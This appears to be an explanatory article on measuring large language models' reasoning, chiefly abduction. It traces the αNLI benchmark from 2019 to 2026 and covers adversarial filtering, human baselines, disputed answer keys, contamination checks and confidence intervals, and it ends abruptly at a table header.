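# How well large language models reason: what has been measured, and why the findings date quickly

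## What is tested when a language model is said to reason

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this type. Since 2019 researchers have published confident but conflicting findings on whether such models can reason. The findings conflict partly because the models have changed a great deal in that time. They also conflict because the word "reasoning" covers several kinds of inference, and because people easily turn a score on one set of questions into a general claim about what language models can and cannot do.

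### Deduction, induction and abduction

Someone at home might know a rule (no web page loads when the router is off), a case (the router is off tonight) or a result (no page loads tonight). From any two of these, they can argue towards the third, and logicians have a different name for each direction.

Deduction is drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Someone who knows that web pages can't load when the router is unplugged, and sees that it is unplugged, can conclude without checking a computer that no page will load. New information can undermine that conclusion only by showing that a premise was false.

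Induction is inferring a general rule from particular examples. A new lodger notices that nothing loaded on a dozen evenings when the router was off, and concludes that nothing ever loads when it is off. The dozen evenings make this rule likely, but it could still turn out to be false on the thirteenth.

Abduction is inferring the hypothesis that would best explain an observation. For example, if a browser shows an error that a dead router would produce, one can infer that the router is probably off. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, uses almost the same example. New evidence can easily overturn the inference. If a neighbour says her pages have stopped loading too, a fault at the internet provider becomes the better explanation, even though the error on the screen has not changed.

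The division is the work of Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American logician who earned his living as a chemist and surveyor. Logicians before him commonly sorted arguments into necessary and probable ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* recounts, he came to think around 1865 that the probable arguments were of two distinct types, and he found them by swapping the parts of a deduction. If all the balls in an urn are red, a sample from it must be red (deduction). If a random sample is red, perhaps the whole urn is (induction). If the urn holds only red balls and these balls are red, perhaps they came from that urn (abduction). He later gave abduction a schema of its own, which in slightly modernised wording runs:

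- A surprising fact, C, turns up.
- If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
- So there is some reason to suspect A.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. It gives reason to suspect that A is true, which still has to be checked. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that the schema cannot describe how anyone first thinks of A, because A already appears in its second line. Igor Douven discusses this problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Peirce nonetheless tied abduction to forming hypotheses. Most philosophers now use the word for judging which of several hypotheses best explains the evidence. Salimi and colleagues combine the two senses in a two-stage account, in which a reasoner first produces hypotheses and then selects among them.

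The border with induction is blurred as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of a person who has seen many gray elephants and no others, and concludes that all elephants are gray. The inference is inductive if it rests on the count alone, but abductive if the person reasons that all elephants being gray would best explain the sightings. The premises and conclusion are the same in both cases. A test that records only final answers cannot show which inference was made, so whether it counts as a test of "induction" or "abduction" depends partly on the label its designers chose.

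### How a test becomes a claim

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such an evaluation into parts, including the task, the system and its settings, the prompt, the metric and the baseline. Changing any of these can change the result even when the model's underlying ability stays the same.

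Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called αNLI in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*. The test-taker reads the start and end of a short story, drawn from a dataset called ART, and chooses which of two sentences better explains what happened in between. The best model got 68.9% right and people got 91.4%. From this and a companion writing task, the researchers drew lessons about "types of reasoning that deep pre-trained language models fail to perform". That phrase covers a whole class of systems, but the pre-trained models they had tested on αNLI were BERT and the first GPT, both from 2018. They had fine-tuned these models, meaning that they had trained them further on examples of the task, which is rarely done when testing current models.

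A benchmark score depends partly on which questions are sampled. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in model-written text, uses fifteen tasks per language from a larger pool, 180 prompts in all, and notes that another random draw would have given a slightly different score. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can also end up in the training data of later models. This is called contamination, and it means that a model may have remembered a correct answer instead of working it out.

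The model must also be specified, and a brand name is not enough to identify it. Carro and colleagues want to know the version, whether it has been fine-tuned, how it was accessed, its settings, any tools it could use and the limit on how much text it could produce. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at a given date, the date is also needed because the group changes within months.

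A model may be given a question with no solved examples (zero-shot prompting) or after a handful of them (few-shot prompting). The prompt may also ask for a chain of thought, reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Reasoning models do this without being asked, because their developers have used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make them work at length before answering. In longer tasks, much also depends on the harness, the software that passes the model its task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. If the harness discards the notes halfway through, the model may fail at a task it was managing well.

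Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's ability, including the prompt, the examples, the reasoning mode, the tools and the number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work on elicitation by the evaluation organisation METR. On certain tasks that required a model to act through software, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. According to the audit, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration rather than about the model.

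A model can fail a test item for reasons other than weak reasoning. A scoring program that searches for the letter B will mark the correct answer "the second option" wrong. The question may be ambiguous, or the model may answer correctly on four runs and incorrectly on the fifth. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore does not diagnose a weakness from one failed item, but looks for consistent failure across items of similar structure.

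The human baseline is the score people reach on the same test, and it depends on who the people are and how researchers combine their answers. The 91.4% baseline on αNLI came from showing each item to three paid online workers and taking the majority vote. Voting raises the score. For example, if three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A model that scores 85% can therefore be below "human performance" but above the typical participant.

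Finally, the paper's abstract usually reports the score without the test conditions. That claim also outlasts the test's usefulness. Benchmarks become saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) wrote in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many models had already largely saturated large benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

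### What people mean by "scale"

Many claims about reasoning concern whether it improves with scale, a word that now has several meanings. It can mean the size of the model, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), together with the amount of text used in its initial training, or pretraining. It can also mean the amount of reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can greatly expand this phase without adding parameters. Finally, "scale" can mean the computation a finished model uses while answering, for example by writing a longer chain of thought or by making twenty attempts and submitting the most common answer.

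The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that earlier progress came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. A 2022 result showing that a larger model did no better than a smaller one on some kind of problem is therefore a result about size, and gives little guidance on what a reasoning model of either size would do with ten minutes to work. Nor does a small reasoning model beating a large ordinary one show that size is irrelevant, because the two models differ in other ways too.

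### What a right or wrong answer supports

A performance claim is about whether a model gets answers right under given conditions, such as "This model, with this prompt, answered 160 of 200 questions correctly." A process claim is about how the model gets its answers, such as "The model compares the explanations and picks the better one." "The model is only matching patterns" is also a process claim, though people often treat it as the cautious default that needs no evidence.

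A score measures how often a model answers correctly, but it is only weak evidence of how the model reached its answers. A student can get a sum right by working it out or by having seen the answer sheet. Salimi and colleagues make the same point about abduction, where higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model is genuinely inferring explanations. Wrong answers are also weak evidence, since a sound method with one slip can produce them. To support a claim about process, researchers need other kinds of experiment. They can change details that should make no difference, withhold part of the question to see whether the model needed it, or examine the computation inside the network. The written chain of thought is limited evidence because a model can produce a tidy argument for an answer it reached some other way.

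A success also supports a stronger conclusion than a failure does. If a model solves a set of fresh problems under some arrangement of prompt, tools and time, it can solve problems of that kind, even if it fails under another arrangement. A failure shows only that the model did not solve the problems as tested. To conclude that it cannot solve them, researchers would have to rule out every other reasonable arrangement, and an experiment tries only a few. In practice, the arrangement often matters. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, observed in 2024 that models which fail zero-shot and without tools often succeed once testers use better methods to elicit their abilities.

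A success shows that a model can do a task only if it did not come from contamination or blind guessing, which is right half the time on a two-choice test. Even then, it does not show that the model does the task reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged", with systems that excel on difficult benchmarks and still fail at some basic tasks, and warns that results on such tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness. A failure in one zero-shot run on one model is far from enough to show that models cannot do a task, though it is all the information a hospital needs if it plans to run that model with exactly the tested prompt and settings. "Cannot" starts to look like a fair description if the failure persists through better prompts, more computation and several generations of models.

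### How far chance can move a score

Even when the model, prompt and scoring rule are fixed, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. This matters more than it used to because, as models approach the maximum score on the big benchmarks, researchers turn to smaller and harder ones, which are expensive to build. Bowyer and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 research-level problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

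The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For a model that gets k questions right out of n, the Wilson interval, which the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927, runs between the two values of

**[ k + z²/2 ± z √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96**

where the minus sign gives the lower end and the plus sign the upper. (The version in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, is the same formula written with the proportion k/n.) In plain words, the calculation treats the model as if it had answered about four extra questions and got half of them right. This pulls the score slightly towards 50%. It then allows a margin on either side, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

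Suppose a model gets 16 of 20 questions right. Its score is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. Another model that got 13 right could easily be just as good. With 160 of 200 right, the score is still 80%, but the interval narrows to 74–85%.

The simpler textbook formula, which gives the score plus or minus a margin, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never err, while Wilson's formula gives a range of 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson's intervals performed well on small tests too.

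The "95%" means that if researchers repeatedly drew fresh sets of questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Some papers use other levels, so their margins are not always comparable. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles in ordinary language, uses Wilson's formula at 90%, with z = 1.645, which gives narrower intervals than 95% would for the same data.

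The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but a model that misreads a passage may miss all five questions about it. The interval then understates the true uncertainty. It also accounts only for random variation in which questions were chosen. If the prompt was poor or the answers had leaked into the training data, a larger test would narrow the interval without correcting the resulting error.

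## Choosing between two explanations: the αNLI test

αNLI (abductive natural language inference) was the first large test of abduction in everyday stories, and researchers still use it seven years later. The best model of 2019 scored 69%. A model tested in November 2026 scored 94%. Neither number means much until one knows where the questions came from and how many of the official answers are right.

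*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gives a typical example. Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something look like part of the act. The question is whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The official answer is the phone, but a reasonable person could defend the other answer, as with many αNLI questions.

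### Where the questions came from

Bhagavatula and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, built the ART dataset from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories with clear beginnings and endings. They kept only each story's first and last sentences, which they called the observations.

For each story, five paid online workers each wrote one sentence of fewer than ten words about what might have happened in the middle. Other workers then edited these sentences to make the story unlikely or inconsistent, changing as few words as possible. The limit was five words according to the paper's main text and four according to its appendix. Small edits keep the plausible and implausible sentences similar in length, vocabulary and style. The instructions also required workers to stay on topic. The resulting dataset has about 20,000 pairs of observations and more than 200,000 explanations.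 A typical story in the training portion has four plausible explanations and nine implausible ones.

A test question needs only one of each, and the choice of pair largely decides how hard it is. The researchers were worried about annotation artifacts, which are accidental patterns in the writing that give the answer away. If workers often spoiled a sentence by adding "not", for example, a model could learn to avoid "not" without reading the story. Their remedy was adversarial filtering, in which a model's own successes determine which questions to replace. It worked like this:

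1. Split the questions at random into two parts and train BERT on one of them.
2. Have the trained BERT answer the other part.
3. Where BERT is right, swap in a different pair of explanations for the same story, one on which BERT leans less towards the correct sentence.
4. Make a new random split and repeat, for 50 rounds in all.

In the early rounds, the procedure replaced nearly every pair that BERT got right. By the end, it replaced only about one in five of them, so the dataset stabilized. The researchers filtered the 1,532 development questions and the 3,059 test questions, but not the training set.

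Filtering cut BERT's score by about 20 points, from over 88%, and the first GPT's from 80% to 63.1%. In a trial run with GPT as the filter, GPT scored 52.6%, barely above chance, while the best version of BERT scored 72.0%. The model used as the filter therefore loses the most. BERT's 2019 score of 69% is its accuracy on questions selected because BERT did poorly on them, so it doesn't show how often BERT would pick the better explanation of an ordinary story.

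The filter had a second side effect. It could pair any plausible sentence with any implausible one written for the same story, including one made by altering a different writer's plausible sentence, so two sentences could become a question without anyone having compared them. When BERT favoured the "wrong" sentence, it may have reasoned badly or the sentence may have been just as good, and the filter kept the question in either case.

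### Weighing both ends of the story

Bhagavatula and colleagues described the task in terms of probability. Call the beginning of the story O₁, the ending O₂ and a candidate explanation h. The best explanation is the one that is most probable given both observations, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, splits that probability into two parts:

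**P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)**

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor is how likely the explanation was once the story had begun. The first is how likely the ending becomes if the explanation is true and the story began as it did. (The full rule also divides by the probability of the ending given the beginning, but that number is the same for both explanations and cannot change which one wins.)

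The paper's example is about a man called Carl, who goes to a shop in desperate need of flour tortillas and comes out very frustrated. Perhaps the cashier was rude, or perhaps the shop had only corn tortillas. Some invented numbers show why the O₁ inside the first factor matters:

| | Rude cashier | Only corn tortillas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening, given how the story begins | 5% | 5% |
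| Chance that an average shopper would then leave frustrated | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that Carl would then leave frustrated | 50% | 90% |
| Product, using the average shopper | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Product, using Carl | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The average shopper doesn't care which tortillas are on the shelf, so a reasoner who considers the beginning and the ending separately favors the explanation about the cashier by ten to one. To choose the one about the tortillas, the reasoner has to remember what Carl came for while reading the ending.

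To see whether this made a difference in practice, the researchers trained versions of BERT that saw only part of each question. BERT scored 59.5% from the two explanations alone, compared with 50% for guessing, which suggests that some artifacts survived the filter. It scored 63.5% when it also saw the beginning of the story, and 66.6% when it saw the ending instead, about two points below the top score.

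With both observations, the version of BERT that weighed them separately scored 68.9% and the version that weighed them jointly scored 68.6%. (The paper's text credits the 68.9% to the joint version, but its results table gives the figures this way round.) On the questions that GPT had filtered, the joint version led by 72.0% to 65.3%. It probably had no such lead on the final questions because it was used to filter them, which removed the questions where joint weighing had helped it.

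Many αNLI questions are also simpler than the tortilla story. For 1,000 test questions, workers judged what was wrong with the incorrect explanation. In 32.5% it did not follow from the beginning, and in 45.3% it did not lead to the ending. In only 22.2% it made a coherent story that was less likely than the correct one. These questions come closest to weighing two plausible explanations, and the joint version of BERT did worst on them, answering 62.5% correctly.

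### The conclusions of 2019

BERT scored 68.9% on αNLI, while people scored 91.4%. Bhagavatula and colleagues also pointed out that a model that scored 88.9% on ordinary entailment questions, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, scored only 58.8% on αNLI after retraining. They took this to show that abduction demands far more than entailment does. The adversarial filter makes the comparison less reliable, because BERT and GPT both scored much higher on the unfiltered questions.

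"Abductive Commonsense Reasoning" also claims that its analysis revealed types of reasoning at which pretrained language models fail, but the evidence for this is weaker. The paper sorts questions by keyword and reports that BERT scored 56.8% on those involving numbers, 65.4% on those involving space and 72.6% on those involving emotions, against 68.8% overall. But only 44 questions involved numbers, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 42% to 70% for that score. The intervals are 57% to 73% for the 130 questions about space and 62% to 81% for the 84 about emotions. All three contain the overall score, so BERT may have been no worse at questions about numbers than at the others.

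The paper's forecast was more careful. Questions filtered with one model were also harder for other models, and the researchers called this "a reasonable indicator, albeit not a guarantee" that ART would stay challenging. BERT's score had also stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples, so more data of the same kind seemed unlikely to close the gap, but better pretraining later closed it.

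### From 69% to 94%

*Embarrassingly Simple Performance Prediction for Abductive Natural Language Inference* (Kadiķis, Srivastav and Klinger, 2022) compared 17 ready-made models on the development questions by training a small classifier on top of each model and leaving the model itself unchanged. Among the large versions, BERT reached 67.0%, RoBERTa 84.1% and ELECTRA 88.5%. These three networks are about the same size, have similar architectures and differ mainly in how their developers pretrained them. The comparison is a little unfair to BERT, because it was used to filter the questions. Even so, RoBERTa came out in 2019, so a reader who concluded that year that networks of this type could not do the task would have been wrong almost immediately.

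Ai2 ran a public leaderboard for αNLI. A system from Zhu, Pang and colleagues (2020), which ranked explanations by plausibility instead of labelling them right or wrong, scored 86.8% there. Kadiķis and colleagues report that by 2022 the best entry had reached 91.18%. The leaderboard listed a human score of 92.9%, a point and a half above the figure in the 2019 paper. On Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, the page *SOTA Abductive Natural Language Inference benchmarks and papers with code* lists a top score of 93.2%, above both human figures, for a model called UD+-XXL. According to a notice on Ai2's leaderboard page for another test, *SciTail*, the institute would archive its leaderboards at the end of April 2025 and accept no new submissions.

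The leaderboard's top systems had trained on examples from ART. Researchers have mostly tested general-purpose language models without that training, and they no longer follow a common procedure. Each group picks its own questions and prompt.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. On αNLI, Llama 3.1 appeared to be near its ceiling at about 85% with 70 billion parameters. On the full development set, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 86.4% and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 85.5%. The largest Llama was still clearly ahead on the study's four other language-inference tests.

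In an April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both scored 87.2% on 500 questions. The prompt told the models to answer with only a 1 or a 2, so they could not write out a chain of thought. The next two sections, on human answers and disputed labels, also give reasons to expect scores to cluster in the high eighties. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at abduction.

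Two comparisons show how much the test's setup affects scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 77.6% when Madaan and colleagues checked which answer letter the base model rated as more probable. A model of the same name and size scored 64.2% in the survey, where it had to write down a digit. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 datasets published in November, asking for a chain of thought raised the small model Qwen-3.5-4B from 71.3% to 87.3%, and GPT-5.6-Luna from 88.0% to 93.3%.

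The same study has the highest recent score, 94.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash when answering directly, compared with 93.3% when it used a chain of thought. The 94.0% comes from 50 questions, each answered three times. The table compares it with earlier results and gives Wilson confidence intervals.

| Date | Model | Questions | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned (Bhagavatula and colleagues) | 3,059 | 68.9% | 67–71% |
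| 2020 | Ranking system, fine-tuned (Zhu and colleagues) | 3,059 | 86.8% | 86–88% |
| By 2022 | Leaderboard's best, fine-tuned (Kadiķis and colleagues) | 3,059 | 91.2% | 90–92% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters (Madaan and colleagues) | 1,532 | 86.4% | 85–88% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Salimi and colleagues) | 500 | 87.2% | 84–90% |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 (Arthur) | 160 | 89.4% | 84–93% |
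| November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (*AbductionBench*) | 50 | 94.0% | 84–98% |

From 2024 onwards the scores climb steadily while the samples shrink. The upper ends of the intervals rise, but the lower ends hardly move. Gemini 3.8 Flash may well be better at this test than GPT-5.4, but a lucky draw of 50 questions could produce the same gap.

Answering the same question again doesn't show how a model would do on a different question, so the three attempts per question shouldn't be counted as 150 separate results. Doing so would make Gemini's interval too narrow, at 89–97%. The study's own margin of 2 points is the spread between the three rounds of answers, so it also leaves out the uncertainty from which questions were chosen.

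### Two human baselines

The human score of 91.4% is the accuracy of a majority vote, not the average accuracy of individual people. The survey by Salimi and colleagues lists it as the human average and notes that the strongest model remains below it. The 2019 paper reports three voters per question in its main text but seven in its appendix, where voters could also answer "none of the above".

Arthur measured the accuracy of individuals, using native English speakers in the United States recruited through Prolific, which supplies paid participants. He kept 120 of them after removing seven who had answered implausibly fast or slow. Each person answered 40 of 160 questions, so 28 to 32 people saw each one. Their average accuracy was 78.8%, with an interval of 76% to 82%.

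He gave the same 160 questions to eight models, seven of them reasoning models. Their scores ran from 82.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Every one of the eight therefore falls between the two baselines. Against a vote, all of them are below human level; against the average participant, all of them are above it. (For the weaker models the lead over the average participant is small enough to be chance.)

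If people made mistakes independently, voting could explain the whole difference between 78.8% and 91.4%. Three voters at 78.8% would reach 88% together, and seven would reach 96%, so the published figure lies between the two. Real people's mistakes aren't independent, which makes voting less effective, so other differences between the studies probably contributed. Arthur told his participants to answer as quickly as they could while staying accurate, and the session took about nine minutes on average. The 2019 workers needed more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Arthur also used only questions whose two explanations differed in length by at most one word, to stop people from using length as a clue.

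The 78.8% figure is more useful for judging whether a model reads a short story as well as a typical person, with some allowance for people having answered in a hurry. To estimate how far careful readers agree with the official answers, the majority vote is more useful. Comparing one answer from a model with the pooled answers of several people confuses these two questions. Likewise, a model that votes over many attempts has an advantage over a single person who gets one.

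### Errors on disputed questions

The official answer to an αNLI question is set by how the sentences were written, and the spoiled sentence counts as wrong. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 judgments on each question in the development set to find out what people in general think. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, also includes questions from two entailment tests, but only those on which earlier annotators had split three to two. The αNLI questions were not filtered this way, so their results describe the test as a whole.

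Madaan and colleagues replaced the official answers with the majority choice of the 100 people. This changed 11% of the αNLI answers, so a model that always predicted the majority choice would score about 89% on the official key. If 100 people were each right 79% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would almost never be wrong. The 11% therefore suggests that people tend to make the same mistakes, or to disagree with the key on the same questions.

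The new answer key changes the models' overall scores only slightly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 86.4% to 87.2% and the 405-billion-parameter version from 85.5% to 86.1%, while two of the six models scored slightly lower. A model's overall score can stay about the same even if many of its answers are marked differently, and because each question has only two possible answers, one can work out how many were.

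The 70-billion-parameter model's two scores can differ only because of the 11% of questions where the crowd's majority answer differs from the official key. On each of these, the model's answer matches one or the other. Its total rises by just 0.85 points when scored against the crowd, so it must have matched the crowd on about 5.9% of all questions and the key on about 5.1%. Under the official key, the model got 13.6% of all questions wrong, so in more than two-fifths of these "errors" it chose the explanation that most of the 100 people also preferred. For the largest Llama, the share is 40%.

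The other errors, more than half of the total, were on questions where the crowd and the answer key agree. The model was presumably wrong on these, although some of the votes will have been close. On the 89% of questions whose answer was unchanged, the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 91%. Madaan and colleagues also found that the largest Llama was less accurate on questions that divided the 100 people more.

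DeepSeek-R1's mistakes follow the same pattern. It missed 17 of Arthur's 160 questions. People averaged 47.8% on those questions, slightly worse than guessing, and 82.5% on the other 143. They scored 48.7% on the questions that at least three-quarters of all the models got wrong. An average near 50% could mean that opinion was evenly split on every question, or that nearly everyone rejected the official answer on some questions and accepted it on others. Either way, many of these questions are poor evidence of a failure to reason.

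One fine-tuned system's score of 93.2% is higher than the roughly 89% that a system would get by always choosing the majority's answer, assuming that the test questions resemble the development questions. Training on ART's examples may teach a model how spoiled sentences tend to look. BERT scored 59.5% without seeing the story, which shows that the sentences contain clues of this kind. If such clues explain the high score, the last few points on the leaderboard measured skill at predicting the answer key more than skill at explaining events.

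### Whether the models had already seen the answers

ART has been public for years, so a current model might have memorized some of it. Arthur argues against this because models trained on the questions should score close to perfect. Instead, they made mistakes where people did, which he takes as a sign that they were reasoning about the problems.

The argument counts only against the possibility that a model memorised the whole answer key, since such a model would reproduce the key even on questions where it is dubious. A model that had memorised a third of the answers and worked out the rest would still make its mistakes on the harder questions, as people do. Shared errors also don't show that a model is reasoning in any particular way. A system that had learned from its training text which events commonly follow which would have difficulty with the same questions. And where the official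 answer is doubtful, a model and a person can both be marked wrong for giving a sensible reply. Arthur acknowledges that he cannot rule out that the models met ART questions in pretraining.

Another of his results is better evidence against pure recall. He ran GPT-OSS-20B at low and high reasoning effort, settings that control how much the model writes before answering. On the 52 questions that people found hardest, its score rose from 53.8% at low effort to 69.2% at high effort. The extra effort did not help on the easiest third. If the model were only recalling answers, writing more first should not help so much. However, the gain is a net eight questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

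Madaan and colleagues looked for contamination directly. They pretrained two models on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using the Llama 3 design with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so that they could search all the training data. For each test question, they measured how much of the text lay within runs of eight tokens that also occurred in that data. They then compared each model's score on the whole test with its score on the questions that had little or no overlap. If contamination had raised scores, the score on the whole test would be higher.

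For αNLI it was hardly any higher, even though a large part of the test showed some overlap. The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from the public source texts, which for αNLI are the ROCStories sentences. Seeing the beginning and end of a story in training does not reveal which invented explanation is marked correct. Seeing the three original middle sentences might help, and a comparison based on the wording of the test question might not detect that. The check also applies only to the two models that the researchers trained. It cannot rule out an effect on Llama 3.1, whose published versions were trained on a different and much larger body of text, or on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose training data cannot be inspected.

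The disputed questions offer a rough test of whether the published Llama models had memorised the official key. A model that had should choose the key's answer even where most people disagree with it. On the 11% of questions where the crowd disagreed with the key, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose the key's answer a little less than half the time, against 91% on the rest. The other five models in the study also split roughly evenly between the key's answer and the crowd's. The models may still have memorised some answers, but one that had memorised the key well would have matched it far more often.

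## Producing and revising explanations

An αNLI question asks the model to pick between two given explanations. Doctors and mechanics rarely start from such a short list. They have to think of possible causes themselves, look for evidence that distinguishes between them, and change their minds if the evidence favors a different cause. Many models now score around 90% on αNLI, but the test doesn't measure how well they do these other tasks.

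### Two stages under one name

The survey by Salimi and colleagues follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in describing two stages. In the first, generation, a reasoner starts from an observation and produces candidate explanations. Some may come from memory, as when a doctor recognises a familiar pattern, and others may be new. In the second, selection, the reasoner compares the candidates and chooses the best one, perhaps because it is simple, fits what is already known, or correctly predicts something else.

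A reasoner can fail to think of the right explanation or fail to select it. A doctor who never thinks of a rare disease can't choose it, however carefully she weighs the others. If she thinks of it but wrongly dismisses it, she has made a selection error, which is the only kind αNLI can detect.

Most of the tasks that researchers call tests of abduction cover only one stage of it. A model may have to choose an explanation from a list, judge whether a proposed cause is plausible, write an explanation in its own words, or supply the missing fact in a proof. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses syllogisms, which are short arguments built from statements such as "all dogs are animals".

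Definitions of abduction also conflict. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of how language models discover hypotheses, limits abduction to forming hypotheses and treats testing them as induction. By that definition, αNLI hardly tests abduction. Studies that disagree about how well models perform abduction may therefore both be right, because they may have measured different tasks.

### Naming a disease without a list

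In April 2026, Salimi and colleagues tested 11 models, from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4. They used one of their datasets, a set of patient cases called DDXPlus, for both stages.

On 400 cases, 11 models ranked a list of candidate diagnoses they were given. GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis first 79.75% of the time and in its top three 98.7% of the time. On 200 cases, the models had to name three likely diagnoses without a list. GPT-5.4 again did best, but its three included the right one in only 63.0% of cases (95% interval 56–69%). All 11 models did worse without the list, by 36 to 48 percentage points.

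Part of this gap comes from the format. A list rules out every disease that isn't on it, so even random guessing will sometimes put the right answer in the top three. Without the list, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked diagnoses against the official ones strictly enough that a sensible answer at a different level of detail could count as a miss. Still, GPT-5.4 nearly always ranked the right disease highly when given its name. In many of the cases it missed without the list, it probably had enough information about the disease but failed to include it in its answer.

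The evidence of a gap is much weaker for everyday stories. In the survey, Gemini 3 Flash preferred GPT-5.4's explanations of ART stories to the human-written ones 71.3% of the time. In *AbductionBench*, the November study by Salimi and colleagues, the models averaged 84.5% on ART when they chose an explanation and 38.2% when they wrote one.

The two results differ mainly because of how the answers were marked. In *AbductionBench*, the judging model had to check whether an explanation matched the reference and give no credit for a different cause. Suppose the reference explanation for Carl's frustrated trip to the shop is that it had only corn tortillas. A model that answers that the shop had closed early gets zero, although this explains his frustration just as well. The 38.2% therefore understates how often models produce a good explanation.

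UNcommonsense, a dataset of ordinary situations with unlikely outcomes, shows how much the choice of metric can change a ranking. The model must explain how each situation led to its outcome. The survey scored these explanations in several ways, including how often the judge preferred them to a crowd worker's and how similar in meaning they were to a reference text, as measured automatically by BERTScore.

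| Model | Preferred to a crowd worker's explanation | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.0% | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.5% | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 16.5% | 89.0 |

GPT-5.4 is far ahead on preference, but it scores lower on BERTScore than a tiny model that wins only one preference comparison in six. BERTScore measures similarity to a reference text, which is a poor measure of quality here because an unlikely outcome can have several good explanations. The preference scores are also limited, because they come from a single judging model.

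Producing an answer is sometimes easy for a model. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on AbductionRules, where it had to supply one missing fact that completes a proof. It scored 21.5% on ProofWriter, where it had to list all the facts any one of which would complete the proof. Both are generation tasks in formal logic, but on ProofWriter a list with one item missing gets no credit.

The survey gave every model the same direct prompt for each task and asked only for the answer. This keeps the comparison between models consistent, but it tests only one way of prompting them. On 250 short murder mysteries from the MuSR dataset, GPT-4o scored 68.0% and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored 60.8%, while people average 92.1%. MuSR was built to test the limits of chain-of-thought reasoning, but the prompt left no room for models to write out their reasoning. Salimi and colleagues advise readers to compare the survey's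 numbers with each other and to be cautious about comparing them with results from elsewhere.

### Detective puzzles

Del and Fishel's *True Detective* (2022) is a collection of 191 mysteries, each about 1,200 words long, from an online puzzle site. In one, a salesman describes a morning in a menswear department. He last saw the victim alive at 10:36, when the victim was returning to his dressing room. Another customer, Justin Tanner, entered the fitting room at 10:45 with a sweater and left the department at 11:04 without buying it. The salesman found the body soon after 11:10. The reader has to pick the murderer from four customers, and the answer is Tanner.

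The paper's subtitle calls the benchmark "undoable for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4". *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a later detective benchmark, gives GPT-4's score on the earlier one as 38%. The table compares this score with the two results from 2026, with Wilson intervals.

| Date | Model | Puzzles | Score | 95% interval |
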